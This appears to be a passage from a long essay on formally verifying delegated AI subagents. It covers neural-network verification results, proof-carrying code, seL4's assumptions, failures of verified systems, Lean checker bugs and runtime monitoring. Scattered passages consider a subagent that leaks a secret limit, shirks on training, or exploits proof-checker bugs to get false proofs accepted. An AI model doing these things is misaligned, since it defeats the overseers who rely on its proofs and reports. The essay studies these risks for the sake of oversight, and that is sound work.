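The budget is a counterexample. Suppose the purchasing subagent receives a million offers with random prices and orders everything. The string that describes this has very high complexity, but the verifier can add up the prices and compare the total with the budget. It can do the same for any finite list, so it can certify every compliant order, however complex. Hasan's assumption about the fraction of compliant strings holds here, because the offers can be anything and buying nothing always complies.

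Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each action, but this would not avoid the limit he describes. An attached proof has to be valid in some proof system, and if no proof of compliance existed in that system, the subagent would have nothing to attach.

### Writing the program and the proof together

The critics' theorems are about verifying arbitrary programs. Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, replies that nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. In the purchasing loop, for example, the test comes immediately before each purchase, so the invariant is easy to find. If a programmer scattered the same test across the program, the program could behave identically but be much harder to verify.

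The center can also leave the proof to the program's author, as in proof-carrying code. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The author might search forever for a proof of a given program, but usually knows why the program should work, and can rewrite the program if that argument is hard to turn into a proof.

Both replies leave the center with a verifier that rejects programs for lack of proof, so the center has to accept some incompleteness. Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as a program that always stops and answers either "true" or "don't know", and prove a version of Rice's theorem for it. Under some technical conditions, a sound verifier of this kind can be complete only for trivial properties. But they also show that if a sound verifier rejects a good program, its designers can add that program to a list of exceptions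 and the verifier remains sound. The designers would need some other way of knowing that the program was good.

### The cost of rejecting good programs

Some programs that keep to their budget have no proof of this in a given proof system. If every such program had a proof, two searches run side by side could decide whether any program keeps to its budget. One would go through all possible proofs that it does, and the other would run the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, looking for a total above the budget. One of the searches would always succeed, but Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides this for every program.

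The laboratory loses nothing when the verifier rejects some of these programs. In an example adapted from another construction by Panigrahy and Sharan, a purchasing program runs the center's verifier on its own text. It overspends if the verifier approves it and buys nothing otherwise. A sound verifier cannot approve it, so the program buys nothing and keeps to the budget. The verifier must therefore reject a good program, and someone can write a new program of the same kind for any improved verifier. But the laboratory has no use for a program that buys nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that this kind of self-reference may be plausible in general-purpose systems.

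A useful program that has no proof may still be equivalent to one that does. The center can take any purchasing program and add a final instruction that returns 0 if the total is above the budget. The new program is easy to prove within budget, whatever the rest of it does. If the original program never exceeded the budget, the final instruction never changes the output, and the two programs compute the same function. The center therefore loses little more than the time taken by one comparison when it requires a proof of the budget limit.

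This method works only for properties that the center can check one output at a time. Suppose the specification also forbids the subagent from revealing to sellers the highest price the laboratory would pay. A bid of 80 looks the same whether or not the program calculated it from a secret limit of 100, so no check of a single bid can detect the leak.

Suppose the center can choose between two programs. The first never receives the secret limit, so it is easy to prove that its bids don't depend on it. This program gains the laboratory 24 a week. The second gains the laboratory 33 a week, but it needs the limit because it also plans the laboratory's spending. Its bids don't depend on the limit either, but nobody has found a proof. If the center insists on a proof, it gives up 9 a week. This is an opportunity cost, meaning the value lost by ruling out a better alternative.

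The loss is not an agency cost in the usual sense. The verified program does everything the center asks and needs no monitoring, and the other program would have been faithful too. Jensen and Meckling might count part of the loss as a bonding cost, since they include profitable opportunities that a manager must pass up because of contractual limits. But improving either program's aims would not recover the 9. The center could recover it only by proving the other program faithful or by using that program without a proof.

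The center doesn't know that the second program is faithful, so it must also consider the loss from a leak. Suppose it sees a 1 percent chance each week that the program leaks the limit, in which case the center gains nothing that week and loses L. The program's expected weekly gain is then 0.99 × 33 − 0.01L, or 32.67 − 0.01L. If L is 200, this is 30.67, and requiring a proof lowers the center's expected weekly gain by 6.67. If L is 2,000, it is 12.67, and requiring a proof raises the center's gain by 11.33. The two choices have the same expected gain when L is 867.

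The center might also be able to monitor the program for 4 a week, rerunning its bids with false limits and stopping it before a leak did any damage. The expected gain would then be 28.67 even if L were 2,000, which is 4.67 more than the verified program provides. The center would be accepting an agency cost of 4 to avoid the larger opportunity cost of running only verified programs.

The opportunity cost grows with the number of copies the center would have run, since a thousand laboratories would each give up 9 a week. It also grows when offers lapse before anyone finds a proof, as can happen under a proof-carrying contract. But the most important factor is the gap in value between the best program that has a proof and the best program that does not. The gap is close to zero for the budget limit. It would be widest if the most capable programs were the hardest to prove anything about.

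## Whether learned components can be verified

The most capable AI programs in 2026 are neural networks. Numbers called weights determine how a network behaves, and nobody writes them by hand. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to them. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the model does well on examples.

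Suppose the purchasing subagent uses a network to score offers. Its code could be very short:

```
for each layer: x := activation(weights * x + bias)
return x
```

An engineer could prove that this code multiplies correctly and always finishes. But the proof would hold for any weights, including weights that give a favored seller the highest score, so the engineer would learn almost nothing from it about what the subagent will buy.

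Cryptography can also prove which computation took place. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that can prove in under 25 seconds that someone correctly ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The center could use such a proof to confirm that a supplier ran the promised network, but the proof would be just as valid if that network favored one seller.

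### Bounding the output of a small network

A verifier has to reason about a network's weights to establish anything about its behavior. For example, suppose a network with two units computes f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input x is the laboratory's shortage of filters, from 0 to 2 boxes, and f(x) is the number of boxes to order. The center wants a proof that the network never orders more than one box.

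The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

1. Since x is between 0 and 2, so is ReLU(x).
2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. An order of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second. The method allows this because it does not require both units to receive the same x.

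The verifier can find a tighter range by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is between 0 and 1. Above 1, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the limit. The verifier has to keep x as a symbol in the upper half so that it cancels, because intervals alone would still give 0 to 2 there.

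Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by enclosing each uncertain unit between two straight lines. Here, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below x − 1. Subtracting both from x gives x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1, which again puts the output between 0 and 1. With 0 as the lower line instead of x − 1, the upper bound on f(x) would be x, which can reach 2, so verifiers search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

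Interval bounds become much looser as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for part of a calculation to save memory. This moved the lower bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and about 790 in a six-layer one.

### Why the work can double with each unit

When linear bounds are too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. A ReLU unit can be on or off, so each split can double the number of cases. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur. In the example above, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. A verifier can also drop any case whose bounds already settle the property, but there may be few such cases.

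In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network. But nobody knows a method that quickly finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Earlier tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Reluplex, which splits on a unit only when it has to, proved properties of networks with 300 units. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. One property was that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 questions in a benchmark based on these networks,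 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. As with undecidability, NP-completeness did not prevent substantial progress on particular programs.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the most recent results of an annual contest between verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Almost a third of the questions concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and without those it settled 91 percent.

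| Networks | Trained parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice over given ranges of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
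| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the contest's winner settled every question about VGG-16. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 questions involved changing only one pixel, while the transformer benchmark excluded easy questions. Still, the transformer result matters most here, because language models are transformers. The transformers in the contest had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them.

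Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the benchmark's designers had also removed most of the questions with counterexamples, so a tool that approved everything would have got the same result. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT lost points for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

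Some errors are ordinary bugs, but others can arise because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them, as in Hoare's example of the toy machine. The contest does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a small checker could confirm, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without such proofs, a center that relied on a verifier would have to include the entire verifier in its trusted base.

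Memory is another practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that standard verifiers need the weights and bound coefficients to fit on one processor. They split the weights of some wide networks between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent without changing the bounds. But when the verifier also had to split cases, the slopes it was optimizing took up more memory than the weights.

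### What the center would want to know

Most of these questions concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an example if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of that example. In the transformer benchmark, each color value in an image could change by 1/255 of its range. For the purchasing network, the equivalent might be that its choice among certain offers stays the same if any price changes by a cent. A seller then couldn't win an order by making a trivial change to its offer.

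A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for inputs near each chosen example, but that answer may be wrong. A network that always chose the same seller would be perfectly robust, because its answer would never change. The proof also covers only inputs near the chosen examples, and next month's offers may not be near any of them.

The sentence classifiers show how much a proof about text can leave out. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then assigns the list to one of two classes. The verifier examines only the small network. It checks whether the network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box containing the lists for several paraphrases of one sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662, so most were false.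 A counterexample earns a verifier as many points as a proof, but it leaves the center without a guarantee, and it may not correspond to a real sentence.

Training a network to be verifiable can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for color changes of up to 2/255, classified 84 percent of the images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design were 57 and 35 percent. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95 percent of these images correctly.

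A few benchmarks test properties closer to what the center wants. In one, networks predict settings for an electrical grid, and the property is that any violation of the physical constraints stays within a tolerance. The winner settled 68 of 69 questions. Another benchmark covers networks used in database and video systems, and some of its properties require a larger input to produce a larger output. The winner proved all 194 properties in that benchmark. If the purchasing network took only a price, a delivery time and a test result, the center could try to prove a similar property, that raising the price never raises the score.

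These properties can be stated because the inputs are measured quantities with known ranges. Nobody has a formula for an honest product description, so the center cannot state the property that matters for a network that reads sellers' messages.

The center might accept a limit on how often the network does something a program can recognize as bad. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that research on certifying transformers has focused on robustness instead of the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Existing estimates of that probability have no accuracy guarantees, and the paper proposes a method to provide such guarantees. Such a limit would be weaker than the budget proof, which allows no violations.

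### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how well a network performs over all its inputs. They used mechanistic interpretability to work out how the network does its task, and then shortened the proof with that explanation.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. They use a simple method. They weight each number exponentially by its size, so that 41 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 40, and then copy the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

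Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular network. Because the theorem holds for every network of the same design, a mistaken explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. The center could therefore accept an explanation from a source it does not trust, as it can with proof-carrying code.

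| Proof | What the calculation does | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | Checks inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst about their order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Subcubic | Relies on more of the explanation to avoid checking those inputs one by one | 70.2% | 2 million |

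The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with the size of the task. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas, going from four numbers to ten would make the brute-force proof about 170 billion times as long, but the cubic proof only about six times as long.

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. The weights contain small irregularities that do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for their worst possible combination. These worst-case errors can add up across several parts of a network until the guarantee is useless. One of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent, far below random guessing. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to the method, and it is likely to be more serious in larger networks.

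Later researchers have obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition (as on a clock face) and related algebraic operations, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). That paper tries to base proofs on crosscoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, but it leaves part of building a formal proof to future work. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find a part of a network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a small region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees about small regions to transformers the size of GPT-2.

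Compact proofs are especially relevant to agency costs because they guarantee how well a network does its job. A proof about each action can prevent a breach, but a guarantee of accuracy would also limit shirking. Such a guarantee requires a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for choosing the best filter. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a figure of 95.3 percent allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If sellers can influence what the network reads, they may steer it toward the inputs on which it fails.

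### Checking the result of training

The center may be able to check whether a subagent trained its network well, even without an explanation of the weights. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced interactive proofs for this purpose in 2021. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that the aim is to verify the result of training with much less computation and data than repeating it would take. The center looks at some random examples and exchanges messages with the learner. It should accept only if the learner's rule probably makes almost as few errors as the best rule in an agreed class.

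The check is easy when the class contains a rule that makes no errors, because the principal can test the learner's rule on random examples. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) gives the number of examples needed as around 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error rate. This number doesn't depend on how many variables each example has. For an error rate of 5 percent, it is on the order of 400.

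Verification is harder when no rule is perfect. Suppose the purchasing subagent trains a network to predict which filters will last, and the network is wrong 20 percent of the time in tests. The center cannot tell from the tests whether that is the best possible result or whether the subagent stopped training early and could have reached 5 percent, so the subagent's effort is hidden again. An interactive proof addresses this by requiring the subagent to convince the center that no other rule in the class would do much better.

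The guarantee applies only to the agreed class of rules and to examples drawn from a given distribution, so it can miss rare behavior. If a network favored a particular seller on one offer in 10,000, a test on 400 random offers would have a 96 percent chance of missing every such case. The center could also inspect the weights, but cryptographic results show that there are limits to what inspection can establish about a model trained by an untrusted party.

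### Replacing the network with readable code

The center could avoid these difficulties by using networks only to discover how to do a task, then writing the subagent as ordinary code. The two-unit network above would become "order the shortage, up to one box". The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained would become `max(a, b, c, d)`, which is always right and is easier to verify than any of the networks.

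AI can already write code for much harder tasks. Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier in the 2026 contest, settled 3,108 questions in the main track with no incorrect answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The language model's skill went into the program, and checking the program doesn't require verifying the model. A merged AI could build many of its subagents this way.

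The usual objection is that readable code would be less capable. Katz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that neural networks often match or surpass handwritten software, and can do things that people find extremely difficult to program. AI has since become much better at programming, which weakens the objection for tasks with a clear definition of success, such as writing a verifier. The objection remains strong for tasks such as judging whether a photograph shows a damaged filter or whether a seller's message is evasive.

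How much capability the center would lose depends on what the unexplained part of the network does. In the transformers that find the largest number, it is mostly noise, and removing it doesn't reduce capability. In a network that reads product descriptions, it might use thousands of faint clues that each make the judgment slightly more accurate. Code that included all of them might be as hard to understand as the weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores links between types of transformer and weighted automata, which are simpler machines that move between states and attach a number to each move. But an automaton would still be hard to read if it needed millions of states.

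For small networks, the center can prove how closely a readable substitute matches the original. One benchmark in the 2026 contest pairs a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with linear formulas that approximate it. Entrants try to prove or refute that the network's output stays within a given margin of the formulas. The winner proved this in 59 of 60 cases and refuted it in the other.

Suppose the center proved that a formula's score for any offer is within 0.1 of the purchasing network's score. If it then used the formula to choose, the chosen offer would score at most 0.2 below the best one on the network's measure, because the formula's score could be 0.1 too high for the chosen offer and 0.1 too low for the best. The center could then replace the network with very little loss. If it could prove only a margin of 5, the network might have skill that the formula lacked, or it might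 be favoring a seller, and the center could not tell which from the margin.

The center could also keep the network but limit its influence. Suppose readable code gives each offer up to 90 points for price, delivery and test results, then adds the network's rating of the seller's description, cutting off any rating below 0 or above 10. Whatever the network's weights are, the code's own score for the chosen offer is at most 10 points below its highest score for any offer. The proof relies only on the cutoff, so it would work for a network of any size. But the limit also applies when the network is right. If it correctly detects a fraudulent description, it can withhold only 10 points, and the laboratory may buy the filters anyway.

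## Whether a proof survives an environment nobody foresaw

The cutoff that limits the purchasing network's influence works only if the processor adds correctly and no other program overwrites the scores, and it helps the laboratory only if the prices and test results are accurate. Every proof about action in the world depends on such conditions. The proof assumes a formal description of the outside world, called the environment model, and shows that the guarantee holds if the model does. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the laboratory can conclude nothing from it.

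### How much to assume

Designers can make a guarantee more robust by assuming less, but they can then prove less. Suppose the purchasing subagent has a budget of 1,000 and pays with cards that each have a limit. The total of the limits it can safely issue depends on what the model assumes about the payment provider:

| Assumption about the provider | Largest safe total of card limits |
|---|---|
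| It never charges more than the limit | 1,000 |
| It charges at most 5 percent more | 952 |
| It charges at most twice the limit | 500 |
| It may charge any amount | 0 |

The first assumption fails as soon as the provider adds a fee. The last one cannot fail, but under it the subagent can never buy a filter. If the specification also requires the laboratory to have working filters, then no program can meet it under that assumption, because buying a filter and not buying one would each violate the specification in some circumstances. Any useful guarantee must therefore assume that some possible events won't happen.

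A guarantee usually depends on many assumptions. If each holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, ten of them all hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a hundred all hold with probability 0.37. For a hundred to all hold with probability 0.90, each could fail only about once in 950 cases. The probability also falls over time. If ten assumptions each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, they will all survive ten years of procurement with probability 0.37.

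A program may behave well by luck after an assumption fails, so these figures are not the probability of a good outcome. They also depend on the assumptions failing independently. The probability that all hundred hold could be as high as 0.99 if a single event, such as a power cut, would break them all together, or as low as zero if no two ever failed together.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small kernel that keeps a computer's programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved that its code in the C language meets a specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. They also publish a list of what they did not prove, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

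- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a proper starting state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to behave normally. The proof checker does not force them to be complete here.
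- No device writes directly to memory, or any that does so behaves properly.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which a secret could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this.

The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long another program takes, and the proof does not rule this out. The developers also assume that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but they expect these two assumptions to cause far less trouble than the others.

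When a proof's assumptions are listed explicitly, developers can work on removing them. The project's original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates C into binary code, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the binary matches the C code, so the assumption is no longer needed there. Other assumptions have to be checked by the user. A message on the seL4 mailing list explains that the kernel cannot in general prevent devices from writing directly to memory, so anyone who builds a system on it has to check that they don't.

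### Where verified systems failed

Past failures of verified software give some idea of which assumptions to worry about. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several servers keep copies of the same data, which is easy to program incorrectly because messages and machines can fail at any moment. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for problems by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

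They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can report that an incorrect program is correct |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out a repeated request twice still passes |

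The connecting code was only a few hundred lines in a typical system, a tiny part of the trusted base, but it linked the model to the real environment. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a kind of message that the network may duplicate. A late duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. If the purchasing subagent's proof assumed that each instruction arrives once, a duplicated message could make the subagent buy the same filters twice.

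One of Verdi's failures occurred in the verified code, but not because of a logic error. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use. Nobody had explicitly assumed that a server would never fall that far behind, and this kind of assumption is the hardest to list.

Compilers provide a larger test. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

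CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, was among them, but its faults lay outside the proof. Six mistranslations came from an unverified part of the compiler. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers, as the developers had expected. The researchers then used about six years of processor time to test a newer version and found no mistranslations. The middle stages, which optimize code, had bugs in every compiler except CompCert.

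The verified parts of these systems did much better than comparable software. Fonseca and colleagues also found that many of the known bugs in mature, unverified distributed systems were in the protocols themselves. A center that delegates to verified subagents can therefore reasonably concentrate its checks on their connections to the outside. This would take much less monitoring than watching everything a subagent does, provided that somebody knows where those connections are.

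### Two proofs with a gap between them

WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, had a fault in how two parts worked together, though each had been proved secure separately. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key, then uses the key to encrypt its traffic. Researchers proved in 2005 that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret, and others had proved that the encryption is secure. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) points out that the encryption proofs apply only if nonces never repeat. A nonce here is a number that goes up by one with each packet of data, so that the device never encrypts two packets in the same way.

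Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed in 2017 how to make the nonces repeat:

1. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth.
2. An attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its nonce to the starting value.
4. It then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, which can let the attacker decrypt them.

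The attack contradicts neither proof, because the attacker never learns the key and the handshake proof did not model when a device installs it. As Vanhoef told a conference that year, the handshake and the encryption had each looked secure on its own for over a decade.

Applying Hoare's rule of composition would have exposed the gap. The handshake's postcondition was that the key is secret, but the encryption's precondition also required a nonce that never repeats. Nobody had tried to join the two proofs formally, which would have required supplying the missing condition. Windows and iOS escaped this version of the attack because they violated the standard by not accepting a repeated third message, though a related attack still worked on them.

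*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the flaw. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact in ways that make them hard to analyze separately. The model reproduces the 2017 attack when the repairs are left out, and was used to prove that certain repairs prevent both this attack and a wider class of similar ones. It came 15 years after the first proof and three years after the attack. That was soon enough for Wi-Fi, but a similar delay might be too long for a subagent that could do irreversible damage.

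### Faults beneath Lean in 2026

Lean is a language for both proofs and programs, so a fault in it can undermine either. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing a file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code with the proofs removed. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

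It did find two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte file with a falsely enormous stated data size crashed the archive reader, which had no proofs. The same file revealed a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped around to about 23, the same fault as in Hoare's toy machine, and the program then wrote far more data than it had room for.

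Lean's proof checker also had faults. A notice published by Openwall (2026) describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that appeared online on July 25. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Three days later a researcher traced the result to a bug in the kernel, and the developers released a fix the same day. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

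Running two checkers is good protection against accidents. If each independently accepts one bad proof in a hundred, both will accept only one in 10,000. The Collatz case shows that this calculation fails against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who finds a bug in each checker can exploit both in one file, even if the bugs are unrelated.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a false statement to be proved, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. An OpenAI researcher had found all three with the company's internal models. According to the release notes, each bug requires specially constructed input, so they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. Proofs in proof-carrying code come from such a source. A center that accepts proofs from a subagent has to assume that a capable subagent could find such a bug too.

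Another false proof shows how a center can limit the risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a function that extracts part of a text and the compiled version of that function. In one case, the result was empty by the logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The proof derived Fermat's theorem from this contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that treats the compiler's answers as true. Lean lists that option among a theorem's axioms, so a center that rejected proofs with unapproved axioms would have rejected this one.

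Such precautions help only if somebody runs the proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports on libcrux, a cryptographic library verified with a different tool. In the specification of one encryption method, decompressing zero could give 832 instead of zero. A supporting lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. The program's code was right in both places. Nobody had noticed the errors because the build system, by default, accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with the developers at the time, but it identifies the lines of code at issue. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, published the same day, Bhargavan (2026) gave the developers' view that documentation has to be precise about what is verified and what is assumed, and said they had begun to revise theirs.

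### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

These failures all concern computers, which people designed and can describe exactly. A purchasing subagent also depends on couriers, sellers and chemicals. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, biology or human behavior. He thinks proofs will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

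One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal flaws would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place.

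The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove that their products are safe. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A full-body simulation would also have to start from measurements of a real body, and in 2024 a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

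Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that the DNA proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. More generally, he argues that a proof about a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong, though he likes formal verification and wants it to remain one of several approaches.

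Defenders answer that Dickson chose an unnecessarily hard property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the example of a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The machine could compare each order with the list, which requires no model of the human body, but the list contains only known dangers. The defenders are right about properties like a budget limit, and Dickson is right about properties like a ban on harmful suppliers.

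The 2024 paper proposes a general framework that combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The argument for this framework is that every decision relies on some model of the world, and people can inspect an explicit model, test its predictions and correct it. The record of verified software supports this. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the code that had failed, and the 2020 model of WPA2 included what the earlier model had left out.

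A model can also be probabilistic, so that the verifier proves a limit on the chance of harm. That limit is guaranteed only if the model is right. Suppose the proven limit is one in a million, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong. The overall chance of harm could be as high as about 1 percent. Lowering the proven limit to one in a billion would hardly change that figure, whereas halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve it.

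Dickson agreed with Tegmark and Omohundro that advanced AI would help to find proofs, but doubted in 2024 that it would soon supply the models. AI has since helped to find proofs, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The doubt about models is harder to judge, because finding a proof takes only computation, while improving a model of sellers or viruses also takes observations.

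Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The program set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's actions against explicit models of particular domains, such as an electricity grid. The agency has since dropped a plan to fund a separate organization for the machine-learning work and put more emphasis on mathematical tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

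### Checking assumptions while the subagent runs

A center that cannot be sure of its model can use a monitor that compares what happens with what the proof assumed and moves the subagent into a safe state if they differ. For the purchasing subagent, the monitor could check every charge against the card's limit and cancel all the cards the first time a charge exceeds it. Fonseca and colleagues suggest something similar for the memory that verified programs use. seL4's developers say that a device driver whose mistakes could halt the system must be verified or placed behind a verified component that checks its requests.

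Monitoring can help a great deal. Suppose monitors catch nine out of ten failures in time among the hundred assumptions that each fail with probability 0.01. Each assumption then has a 0.001 chance of failing unnoticed, and the probability that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, up from 0.37 without monitoring. In return for this lower risk of harm, the center accepts a 60 percent chance that the subagent will have to stop at some point.

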